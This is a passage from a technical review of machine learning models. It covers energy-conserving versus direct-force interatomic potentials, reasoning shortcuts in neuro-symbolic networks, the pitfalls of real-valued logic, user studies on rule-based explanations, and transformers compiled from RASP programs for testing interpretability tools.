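The last two versions also failed, even though they compute their forces from an energy. If the network considers only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, the energy jumps when one neighbour replaces another. Without smoothing, the energy surface is too rough where atoms enter or leave the network's range. The surface has to be smooth enough for the finite steps of a simulation. Fu and colleagues conclude that conservative forces are necessary for stable simulations but not sufficient.

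Models that predict forces directly also predicted vibrations poorly, because vibrations depend on how the forces change when atoms move slightly. With displacements of 0.01 ångströms, ORB's average error in the highest vibration frequency was 309 kelvins (the benchmark expresses frequencies as temperatures), compared with 21 for eSEN. Increasing the displacements to 0.2 ångströms reduced ORB's error to 61 kelvins.

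Conservative forces do not ensure the right energy either. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* that the true energy changes at a rate equal to each atom's speed times the force error along its direction of motion, summed over all atoms. They simulated a battery interface with 474 atoms twice, starting the same structure moving in different directions. One run had an 11.6% larger maximum force error, but its force errors did 36.1% less work because less of the error pointed along the motion.

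They also tested an oscillator whose model was corrected each time the program calculated the true force. The model conserved its learned energy between corrections, but the true energy rose by an average of 52% over the run. The limit on a Hamiltonian network's energy error applies only while the learned energy function stays the same, and each correction changed that function.

### Direct training, conservative use

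Bigi and colleagues kept most of the speed of direct forces by first training a network to predict energies and forces separately, which is fast, and then fine-tuning it so that the forces come from differentiating the energy. The resulting model was as accurate as a conservative model trained from scratch and took about a third of the training time. Fu and colleagues used the same strategy with eSEN and cut training time by 40%. The finished model's forces are conservative however it was trained, because it computes them by differentiating the energy at every prediction.

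A simulation can also combine direct and conservative forces. In Bigi and colleagues' scheme, the program uses direct forces to move the atoms at every step and conservative forces to correct the motion at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the scheme required only about 20% more computation than direct forces alone. Correcting only every sixteenth step made the simulation unstable.

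Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a network with 730 million parameters without building in rotational symmetry, the rule that turning a molecule must not change its energy. The network learned the symmetry well enough to match the best models that have it built in. They estimate that about 20,000 rotated copies of an atom's surroundings would cover the possible orientations, and a large dataset already contains many similar arrangements in different orientations. They know of no comparably simple way to teach energy conservation by adding examples.

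On their evidence, direct-force models often do worse in use, even with equal or better test accuracy. They recommend using direct forces for pre-training or in combination with conservative ones. In the November 2026 review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz similarly say that the choice depends on the application, and that direct forces may be sufficient for some searches for stable arrangements. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) is more negative, arguing that drift limits direct-force models to simulations too short for realistic applications.

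### Why pendulums and atoms give different answers

Simulation length explains part of the difference. The direct PET model heats water by only about 0.7 degrees in a tenth of a picosecond, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. At that rate, the temperature would rise 700 degrees over the 100 picoseconds that Fu and colleagues simulated. Gruver and colleagues' rollouts were long compared with the training trajectories, but may still have been too short for a small, steady energy error to outweigh the other errors.

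The choice of measure matters at least as much. Gruver and colleagues scored the predicted state. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the state can grow exponentially, while their upper bound on the energy error grows only in proportion to time. Every model's predicted positions therefore soon become inaccurate, whether or not the model conserves energy. People who simulate water rarely need each molecule's exact position. They want the water's temperature, structure and diffusion rate, and a slow gain of energy makes all of these wrong.

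Whether the system is isolated also matters. In the thermostat experiments, each tenfold increase in the thermostat's strength reduced the excess temperature roughly tenfold, because the temperature settles where the thermostat removes heat as fast as the errors add it. Friction likewise removes energy that errors add to a damped pendulum, which helps explain why the second-order model was good enough there. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) therefore advises against using energy conservation alone to judge simulations that have thermostats or are driven from outside.

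This account also fits the coordinates used in atomic simulations. These are Cartesian, and Gruver and colleagues found that learning an energy in Cartesian coordinates made the motion no easier to learn. In Fu and colleagues' test on materials, the two types of force were almost equally accurate, and the difference appeared only in simulations.

The studies still disagree about energy drift. Gruver and colleagues found that the true energy drifted steadily in Hamiltonian networks too, whereas the conservative models of water kept a steady temperature and the energy error in Kemunto and colleagues' study levelled off. Simulating the multi-link pendulums for much longer, with a Hamiltonian network and a second-order direct model of equal accuracy, would show whether the Hamiltonian network's error also levels off eventually.

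## Whether the symbols mean what their labels say

People who read the reason for a decision off a compiled network rely on a short argument:

1. The network computed its output through the operations on the decision path.
2. Every node on the path has a label, such as "pedestrian" or "AND".
3. Each node's value tracks what its label names.
4. So the labels on the path give the reason for the decision.

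Node-level compilation ensures that the first premise holds, and the designer supplies the labels. The third premise, that the labels are accurate, can fail even when the trace is perfectly faithful. The "pedestrian" node, which is an input to the rules, may respond to something other than pedestrians, or training may have changed what the "AND" node inside the rules computes.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

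Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. An image network turns each camera picture into symbols, and a rule turns the symbols into a decision. If the training data record only whether the car should stop, the image network could learn to switch on "red light" for pedestrians as well as for red lights, and every decision would still be right. When a pedestrian crossed in front of a green light, the trace would show "red light, therefore stop", which is a valid inference from a false premise.

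The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Even though the new rule is correct, the vehicle drives at a pedestrian because it mistakes the pedestrian for a red light.

The second case uses three images of handwritten digits. The network is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third, without being given the sum. A network that outputs 0 for every image satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

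Both are reasoning shortcuts, in which the system satisfies the rules and gives right answers but attaches the wrong meaning to the symbols. The outputs are still guaranteed to follow the rules, so someone who only needs correct, rule-abiding outputs on familiar data may never notice the shortcut. But shortcuts undermine formal verification. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on gives little assurance about real pedestrians if they switch on "red light" instead.

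### Counting the alternatives

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model fits the training answers as well as any model of its kind can, but its symbols still differ from the true concepts. More training on the same answers therefore cannot remove the shortcut.

They also give a way to count shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the symbols the network assigns to them, and β the rules that turn symbols into an answer. The network gets every training answer right if

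β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The correct assignment, α(g) = g, always meets this condition. Any other α that meets it is a shortcut.

In the driving example there are four possible scenes: a red light, a pedestrian, both, or neither. The first three require a stop. The network can label each of these three scenes as any one of the three without changing the answer, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data contain all four scenes.

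The count assumes that the image network can learn any assignment, and a more restricted network can learn fewer. Suppose the task is to add two digits, and the training data cover every pair. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network that processes both images together can output 8 and 2 for every pair that sums to 10. If the same network reads each image separately, it must give two 7s the same symbol, and 7 is the only digit that makes 14 when added to itself. The same argument determines the symbol for every other digit.

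Real-valued logic does not remove the problem. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), softening the rules usually preserves every solution that gave the right answers under the strict rules, including the unintended ones. The argument should also apply to a Logical Neural Network that gets its inputs from an image network, although the experiments below tested other designs.

A designer can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a program that searches for all the assignments a set of rules allows, and another that adds constraints until only the intended one remains. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts when there are too many to list.

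### How often networks learn shortcuts

Training doesn't always find a shortcut that exists. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three designs until they had about 30 runs of each that fitted the answers almost perfectly. The designs were DeepProbLog, which computes the exact probability of each answer from the rules and the predicted symbols; Semantic Loss, a form of loss-level compilation; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. The two tasks were adding two digits and telling whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd. The training data covered every combination.

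| Share of runs with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each input read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reading the inputs separately did not ensure that the symbols matched their labels when the data had gaps. In a second digit task, the data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could therefore swap the meanings of even and odd digits without changing any sum. Logic Tensor Networks had an F1 score of 98.1 out of 100 on the sums but only 0.3 on the digits.

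*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) has the most detailed recent measurements. Xu counted individual examples in which the network reached the right answer from wrong symbols, instead of counting affected runs. There were 94 of these shortcuts in 40,000 evaluations of digit arithmetic, or about 0.2%. All 94 were in multiplication problems with an answer of 0, where one digit must be 0 and the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, every shortcut was in a problem with an answer of 7.

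Ordinary misreadings explain many of these cases, since misreading one digit doesn't change the answer if the other digit is 0. From each network's error rates, Xu expected 6.2 such cases per training run and found 9.4. Training on the answers seems to produce more shortcuts than chance would, but at a far lower rate than in the 2023 runs. The two results are compatible because the frequency of shortcuts depends on how many alternatives the rules, the data and the network allow.

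### Concept labels, extra tasks and corrections

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. Concept bottleneck models, for example, first predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "red light", then compute the decision from them.

On real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog trained without concept labels scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Without the labels, the network had evidently improved its decisions by using the symbols to mean something other than their names. Even a network trained only on the concept labels reached 60.3 on the concepts, so part of the remaining error comes from hard images and poor annotations.

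Adding concept labels does not guarantee that a network learns the intended concepts. In the digit task with 16 pairs, adding concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. Also adding a loss term that encourages the network to use all the digits raised the score to 88.0.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) makes concept labels more effective by using the labelled examples in every training step. Its network turns each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples to form a prototype. It then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on the even-and-odd digit task, and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. The method also improved the concepts in driving scenes, but the overview by Marconato and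 colleagues lists both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as not preventing every shortcut there. The theory behind prototypes assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is more plausible for digits than for pedestrians in traffic.

Training on a second task can replace concept labels if it rules out the wrong assignments of meanings to symbols. With training data containing only three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on recognizing the digits when it learned sums, 37.6 when it learned products and 99.8 when it learned both.

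Whether an extra task rules out wrong readings of the digits depends on the task. Suppose the training pairs are (4, 5) and (3, 2), with sums of 9 and 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 gets both sums right. It also correctly answers whether the first digit is larger, but it gets the products wrong, computing 3 × 6 = 18 instead of 20 for the first pair. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 gets all the sums and products right, so the overview's statement that these two tasks together leave only the correct reading is not quite true for these pairs. Only the sum, product and comparison tasks together rule out every wrong reading.

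An extra rule can also help symbols match their labels. If the designer adds that a light cannot be red and green at once, a network that represents pedestrians as red lights breaks the rule whenever someone walks in front of a green light. This works only if the training data contains such scenes, and a task like addition has no sensible rule to add.

Users can also correct individual symbols. Marra and colleagues list this among the promising methods but give no measurements. Users have little reason to check the symbols when a shortcut still produces the right answer, such as a car stopping when it should. The overview therefore recommends directing people to the doubtful symbols. A method called bears trains five to ten networks that all give the right answers, while encouraging them to assign symbols differently. Where the networks' assignments for a symbol differ, the training answers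 have not settled its meaning, and a person can label those cases first. This needed fewer labels than asking about the cases where a single network had low confidence, because networks with shortcuts tend to give their wrong symbols high confidence.

These remedies help less if the network learns its rules as well as its symbols. Wrong symbols and wrong rules can then compensate for each other, and labels can make the symbols accurate without making the rules correct. Naming the symbols after training, as Bizzaro and Daniele did in their tic-tac-toe test, works only if the network hasn't given different concepts, such as 3 and 5, the same symbol.

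### An AND that ignores one of its inputs

The rest of the path can also lose its meaning. For example, a node labelled "hot AND vibrating" in weighted Łukasiewicz logic has weights that set how much each input's shortfall from 1 counts. Training could leave the first weight at 1 and lower the second to 0.1.

| Hot | Vibrating | Output, weights 1 and 1 | Output, weights 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
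| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The node's output now indicates little more than heat. A hot bearing that is not vibrating gets 0.9, which counts as True at a threshold of 0.9. An engineer who trusts the label would conclude that the network had detected vibration.

Riegel and colleagues' constraints rule out such weights, but a Neural Reasoning Network allows them. The drift is easier to find than a reasoning shortcut because finding it requires no labelled data. An engineer can feed the node the four combinations of 0 and 1 and compare the results with the truth table of AND, or read the weights.

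### When "x and x" is not x

Even with all weights at 1, a real-valued AND may not behave as its label suggests. In classical logic, repeating a condition changes nothing, but Riegel and colleagues note that real-valued logics do not guarantee this. If x is 0.7, then "x and x" is 0.7 in Gödel logic, 0.49 in product logic and 0.4 in Łukasiewicz logic.

Gödel logic preserves this equivalence but breaks the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For x = 0.7, it gives "x and not x" a value of 0.3, whereas Łukasiewicz logic gives the correct value of 0.

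If NOT is 1 − x, no formula for AND can satisfy both the law that "x and x" equals x and the law that "x and not x" equals 0. When x is 0.5, "not x" is also 0.5, so both expressions are the same calculation, 0.5 AND 0.5. The first law requires a result of 0.5 and the second requires 0.

This matters whenever someone rewrites a rule to make it easier to read. Suppose "hot" is 0.8 and "vibrating" and "noisy" are both 0.9. In Łukasiewicz logic:

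- "(hot and vibrating) and (hot and noisy)" gives 0.7 AND 0.7 = 0.4
- "hot and vibrating and noisy" gives 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.6

The rules are equivalent in classical logic, but with a cut-off of 0.5 they lead to opposite decisions. If the network computes the first and the explanation shows the second, the explanation is unfaithful. The form of the rule also affects training, since each version has a different gradient.

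With unit weights and inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the classical equivalences hold. Exact probability calculations, such as DeepProbLog's, also avoid the problem for values between 0 and 1, because they treat both occurrences of "hot" as the same event. However, they require a sum over combinations of symbols, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

### Coordinates invented from pixels

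Hamiltonian networks have a similar problem with their inputs. In most experiments, the designer measures the position and momentum, so their meaning is fixed. In the image task, however, Greydanus and colleagues gave the system only pictures of a pendulum. An encoder compressed each pair of successive frames into two numbers, z_q and z_p. The Hamiltonian network learned an energy function of these numbers, and a decoder turned them back into pictures.

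The labels "position" and "momentum" are then only names for the encoder's outputs. Many choices of coordinates describe the same motion, each with its own energy function. For the spring with energy ½(q² + p²), all four choices below satisfy Hamilton's equations exactly.

| z_q | z_p | Learned energy | Energy at q = 1, p = 0 | Is z_p the rate of change of z_q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | p | ½(z_q² + z_p²) | 0.5 | yes |
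| 2q | p/2 | z_q²/8 + 2z_p² | 0.5 | no |
| 2q | 2p | ½(z_q² + z_p²) | 2 | yes |
| p | −q | ½(z_q² + z_p²) | 0.5 | yes |

In the last row, the coordinate labelled "position" is the momentum. The system still predicts the motion perfectly and conserves its energy, much as the driving system stopped correctly even though it labelled pedestrians as red lights.

Greydanus and colleagues added a loss term to push the coordinates towards the usual kind, in which z_p behaves like the rate of change of z_q:

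extra loss = (z_p − (z_q in this frame − z_q in the next frame))²

This discourages the encoder from stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other, as in the second row of the table. It still allows the third and fourth rows, so the scale of the energy and even the identity of the coordinates remain undetermined. The pendulum in the images swung at most 30 degrees, and at such angles it moves almost like a spring, so nearly the same ambiguity applies to the experiment.

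The sign of z_p is another example. The printed formula subtracts the next position from the current one, which makes z_p the negative of the velocity. Taken literally, the formula inverts the learned energy, so it is highest where the pendulum hangs at rest. The predicted motion is the same with either sign.

The term is also only a penalty, so it guarantees nothing on new images. The learned coordinates resembled the pendulum's true ones when the team plotted them, but confirming what z_q represents would require measuring the pendulum's angle in a few frames and comparing the two. Those measurements would serve the same purpose as concept labels in the driving task.

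### Measured inputs and testable symbols

Defenders of compiled networks can reply that in many applications the network doesn't have to learn its symbols. In a table of housing data, "median income above 5" is a comparison with a recorded number, and training cannot change the column's meaning to "near the coast". The same is true of the measured angles and momenta given to a Hamiltonian network. Neural Reasoning Networks and the medical uses of Logical Neural Networks work on such tables, so the kind of reasoning shortcuts found with images mostly don't affect them.

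The reply does not cover the nodes above the inputs, whose meanings can still drift from their labels. It also does not cover errors in the table itself, such as readings from a faulty sensor in a column labelled "vibration".

With images, explicit symbols are useful because people can test them. A few dozen photographs of pedestrians at green lights would expose the driving shortcut, because "red light" would switch on and "pedestrian" would stay off. Photographs of pedestrians at red lights would reveal much less, because they don't separate the two concepts. An ordinary network that goes straight from pixels to "stop" has no node labelled "pedestrian" to check, so researchers would first have to find out whether any part of it represents pedestrians.

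## Whether people can read and use the explanations

Even if every label in a compiled network is accurate, a person may not be able to follow how the network reached its answer. Writing the network as an exact formula doesn't guarantee that people can follow it, because many ordinary neural networks have exact formulas too.

### Ordinary networks as logical formulas

Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen proved in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) that fuzzy logic formulas can express every network of a common type. Signals in these networks flow in one direction, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and all weights are fractions. The activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The theorem does not cover other activation functions or the attention layers that language models use to pass information between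 words.

The formulas belong to Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every fraction from 0 to 1. Truth values must stay in that range but a neuron can output numbers of any size, so the translation assumes a limit on the inputs and converts each value x to (k + x)/(2k), where k is large enough for the whole network.

In an example from Heiman and colleagues, four neurons compute the formula "if 1/3, then half of p". When p is 0.4, the formula's value is 1 − 1/3 + 0.2, or about 0.87. The arithmetic is simple, but a person could not check or dispute "if 1/3" as a reason.

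Larger networks produce much longer formulas. The translation scales the weights up to whole numbers and replaces multiplication with repeated addition, so a weight of 0.37 could become 37 copies of its input. A neuron with ten such inputs would have a formula of 370 terms. With three such layers, the full formula would have 370³ terms, or about 50 million. Heiman and colleagues call it "debatable" whether fuzzy logic is easy for people to process.

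Logic gate networks have simple parts but can be just as hard to follow. A person can read a single gate, such as "hot and vibrating", at a glance. Reading one gate per second without a break, they would need more than 13 hours for the 48,000-gate digit network of Petersen and colleagues, and almost two years for their largest network, which has 61 million gates. They would still have no summary of what the gates do together. In *Neural Reasoning Networks*, Carrow and colleagues accept that such networks are transparent in a sense, but consider them uninterpretable in practice because they can grow so large.

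### Measuring size and faithfulness

Carrow and colleagues measured the size and faithfulness of the explanations from their own Neural Reasoning Networks (NRNs), using a test called Single Deletion for faithfulness. They compared NRNs with neural additive models, random forests and SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide a model's prediction among its features.

| Method | Average size | Single Deletion, by amount | Single Deletion, by rank | Seconds to compute |
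|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Reasoning Network | 14.8 rules | 0.83 | 0.80 | 270 |
| Neural additive model | 21.3 features | 0.74 | 0.74 | 194 |
| Random forest, own scores | 21.3 features | 0.80 | 0.73 | about 0 |
| Random forest with SHAP | 21.3 features | 0.91 | 0.79 | 6,005 |

The size of an NRN explanation is the number of conditions in it, which the team calls rules. The other methods give every feature an importance score, so the size of their explanations is the number of features in the dataset. The NRN's explanations are 31% shorter by this count, but a rule usually takes longer to read than a score. For example, the eight rules for the Californian district with high house prices contain 13 cut-off values, whereas a list of importance scores would contain eight numbers.

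The rules also contain more information, since a score for income does not show which incomes lead to a high price. But a reader in a hurry can look at only the five highest scores, whereas leaving a condition out of a rule can make the rule false. Comparing the number of rules with the number of features therefore doesn't show which explanation is easier to use.

Single Deletion tests whether the features with high importance scores are the ones the model depends on. The researchers disturb one feature at a time and measure how much the model's accuracy on test data changes. Suppose disturbing income, rooms and house age lowers the accuracy score by 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. Importance scores of 5, 2 and 1 would be proportional to these drops, giving a correlation of 1.

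SHAP's importance scores for the random forest matched that model's behavior more closely by amount than the NRN's scores matched the NRN's behavior, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.83. The two were almost equal by rank, and SHAP took 22 times as long. These correlations don't measure whether people understand a random forest better than an NRN.

The test can also underrate a feature that the model uses. If a network raises an alarm when a bearing is "hot or noisy", and hot bearings are nearly always noisy, disturbing the temperature changes few alarms because the noise still triggers them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the results of such tests depend on how the researchers disturb the features, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

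More importantly, Single Deletion checks the NRN's importance scores, not the sentences that users read. The scores could be accurate even if a sentence gave a wrong cut-off value or used AND to join two conditions that were alternatives in the network.

### A rule list for hand gestures

RL-Net is a neural network that learns an ordered list of if-then rules. It uses the first rule whose conditions all hold, or a default rule if none applies. In *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks*, Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025) trained it to recognize five hand gestures by radar. The inputs were the hand's distance and speed, two angles and the signal strength. Fixed thresholds turned these inputs into yes-or-no conditions. Six people provided data for the general model, and six others for adapting and testing it.

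The original design had an F1 score of 84.1% and used about 240 conditions. Batch normalization, a standard way of keeping a layer's values in a stable range during training, raised the score to 90.4% and reduced the number of conditions to 75. The team then chose the final model with a heavier penalty on long rules, which left 56 conditions and a score of 90.1%.

Next they adapted one model to each of the six new people. Accuracy rose from 90% to about 93% on average. Every adapted model had five rules, with 11 to 36 conditions in total and an average of 27, or about five per rule.

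Seifi and colleagues conclude that RL-Net outperforms fully transparent models, but it does so only before adaptation. MIRA, a rule-based system without a neural network, scored 79.7% before calibration to each person and 94.9% after it. XentricAI, a conventional neural network with SHAP explanations, scored 95% before adaptation and 90.2% after it. The 90.2% can't be fairly compared with RL-Net's score because it comes from a harder task, in which the network also had to detect whether anyone was making a gesture.

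Twenty-seven conditions fit on a page, but the order of the list makes them harder to read. The fourth rule applies only if the first three do not, so explaining why it applied also means finding a failed condition in each earlier rule. Training tended to delete rules near the top of the list and keep long ones near the bottom.

The number of conditions varied considerably between training runs. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which describes a rule network for predicting the next event in a sequence, reports that the learned rules can also vary between runs, although the network recovered the true rules from artificial data. Such a rule shows a user what one trained network does, but it is weak evidence about gestures or machines in general if another run gives different rules with the same accuracy.

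### Predicting a model from its rules

Neither Carrow and colleagues nor Seifi and colleagues tested their explanations on users, as both teams acknowledge. The best available evidence comes from studies that gave people explanations, such as rules, for other kinds of model.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments in which people answered questions using sets of rules. Longer rule sets slowed people down but had much less effect on their accuracy. Naming a combination of conditions also slowed them down. The follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), explains that the researchers had expected names to help because they shorten the rules. The intermediate nodes of a compiled network are often named combinations of this kind, so labelling them may make a decision slower to follow.

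In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested whether people could predict a small neural network's decisions about mushrooms or wine. The 340 participants saw a decision tree, a list of weights, or a random mix of the two. They made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory. The trees had only two or three levels and agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so a person who followed a tree perfectly would have scored 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

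With the tree in view, people predicted 78.7% of the mushroom decisions and 74.8% of the wine decisions. From memory, they predicted 63.9% of each. Weights were easier to remember than the tree for wine, where people predicted 72.3% of the decisions from memory. But even with the weights in view, people predicted only 65.6% of the mushroom decisions, fewer than with the tree in view. A further 300 people failed a simple comprehension test and did not take part, so the general public would probably do worse.

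Participants then had to change one feature of each example so that the network's decision changed. For wine, they succeeded in 26.8% of attempts with the tree and 43.6% with the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the tree, whose cut-offs did not match the points where the network's decision changed. A compiled network that shows its actual cut-offs would avoid this problem, but the study did not include one.

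#### When the explanation is fully correct

Baer and colleagues tested how much faithfulness helps. They showed 200 people a series of curves and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly which part of the curve determined each answer. A peak there meant class A and a valley meant class B. A highlighted region overlapped this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

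| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so inaccurate explanations were nearly useless. But even with fully correct explanations, many people stayed close to chance, and most could not describe the pattern afterwards. The explanations only highlighted where to look, and a rule that named the peak or valley would probably have helped more. Still, the experiment shows that people can fail to understand a simple model from a perfectly faithful explanation.

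#### When people rely on the rules

People who find a rule convincing may not make better decisions with it. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants made four decisions with the help of an AI's predictions about business processes. Those who received rules averaged 2.27 correct decisions before seeing the rules and 2.23 afterwards, but their confidence increased. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often make people rely more on an AI's predictions, including wrong ones.

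Compiled networks also have this risk. If a network has learned a bad rule, a faithful explanation will show that rule. An expert may notice the mistake, but someone who knows less may find the rule plausible and trust the prediction more.

### Editing the rules

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a model better when they can change its rules. Their program turns a decision tree written by the user into an equivalent neural network, which it can then train further. The 43 participants were students at one university. One group could only read the model's rules, another could edit them, and a third could edit them with suggestions from the AI. The table shows how often each group correctly predicted the model's decisions when they could see the rules.

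| Task | Read only | Edit | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The differences are large, but the groups were predicting different models. People who edited the rules predicted a model they had partly written, while the read-only group predicted one that the researchers had deliberately trained on data that differed from the background rules they gave participants. The 14 people in the "edit" group also appear to have come from an earlier design study, although the paper describes random assignment. The results show that people can predict a model built from their own rules, but they are weaker evidence that editing helps people understand a model someone else has trained.

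Chen and colleagues also warn that a user with little knowledge of the subject can teach the model their own mistakes. In their design study, most people preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate rules that the program provided.

#### Edits that change behavior as intended

The most direct evidence on editing comes from *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025). Its network has a layer of AND nodes and a layer of OR nodes, and learns to choose actions by trial and error. After training, the program sets every weight to −6, 0 or 6, which makes each node an exact logical operation. The paper proves that the resulting network and its written rules always give the same true-or-false answers, and that either can be translated into the other.

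The researchers trained the network to move through a corridor with three doors, then changed what it had to do at the end. In one version it had to perform the door-opening action in front of the goal instead of walking into it, and in the other it had to perform the action while standing on the goal. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed at both. The researchers rewrote a few of their network's rules by hand and converted them back into weights. The edited network completed both new tasks in the fewest possible steps, without retraining.

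This is a clear success, but the problem was very small and the people who edited the rules had also designed the system. One of the edited rules was "move forward if a₂ holds and a₁ does not". The network had learned the symbols a₁ and a₂ itself from the visible grid of squares, so the editor first had to work out what they meant. The proof does not cover how the network derives these symbols from the grid.

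Setting the weights to −6, 0 or 6 can also change what the network does. In one failed run, an OR node had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, so one input counted much more than the others. Rounding made all three weights 6, and the network then chose two actions at once. In blackjack, the extracted rules won 40.8% of games, compared with 42.2% for the trained network. In a taxi simulation, the processed networks failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions. An editor should therefore test the rounded network before changing any rules, so that they can tell whether a new error came from the edit or the rounding.

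People can also add rules during training. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes a network that keeps a pool of rules and learns which one to apply to each example. When the researchers added correct rules partway through training, the network began to use them, and the rules it had already learned changed until they were correct too. This improved the model, but the person adding a rule cannot predict exactly how training will change the others.

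### Rules extracted after training

Another option is to train an ordinary network and extract rules from it afterwards. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which does this for image networks. For each image, the program records whether each of the network's last filters responds (1) or not (0). A rule learner then finds rules that predict the image's class from these values. The program names each filter after the objects that overlap most with the areas where the filter responds. A resulting rule might be "it is a bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow but no sink".

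Fidelity, a common measure of how well such rules match the network, is the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) calculates it separately for each rule. If a rule applies to 200 cases and the network gives the same answer in 190 of them, the rule's fidelity is 95%.

High fidelity doesn't show that the network uses the same reasoning as the explanation. A network could recognize bedrooms by their lighting and still agree with the rule about beds and pillows on nearly every photograph. The agreement may also disappear when the input changes. The trees in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study agreed with the network in 90% of cases but were a poor guide to changing its decisions about wine.

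Sawant and Krejčí advise caution with extracted rules, because they often approximate where a network's answer changes rather than how the network computes it. A user can avoid this mismatch by running the extracted rules in place of the network, as NeSyFOLD allows. However, the filters that supply the symbols remain opaque, and their names may be wrong.

Built-in rules avoid the gap as well, as long as the network runs the same rules that the user sees.

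### Programs compiled into language models

Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody has written down rules for most of what they do. But researchers have compiled small programs into transformers, the type of network that language models use. They write the programs in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that each instruction corresponds to a part of a transformer. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

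These transformers are useful mainly for testing interpretability tools. Researchers usually have no known correct explanation of a trained model to compare a tool's results with, but they do have one for a compiled transformer. If the program counts how often each letter occurs in a word, for example, they know which components do the counting and can check whether the tool finds them. Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way to test a method that searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behavior.

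*TracrBench* (2024) is a collection of such tests. It contains 121 programs, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). A language model drafted the programs, but only 49 were correct, so the researchers wrote the others by hand. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

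A tool can pass these tests and still fail on a real language model, because compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. To address this, researchers later trained more realistic transformers to follow a collection of 86 programs. During training, they swap internal values between examples and require the output to change as it would in the program.

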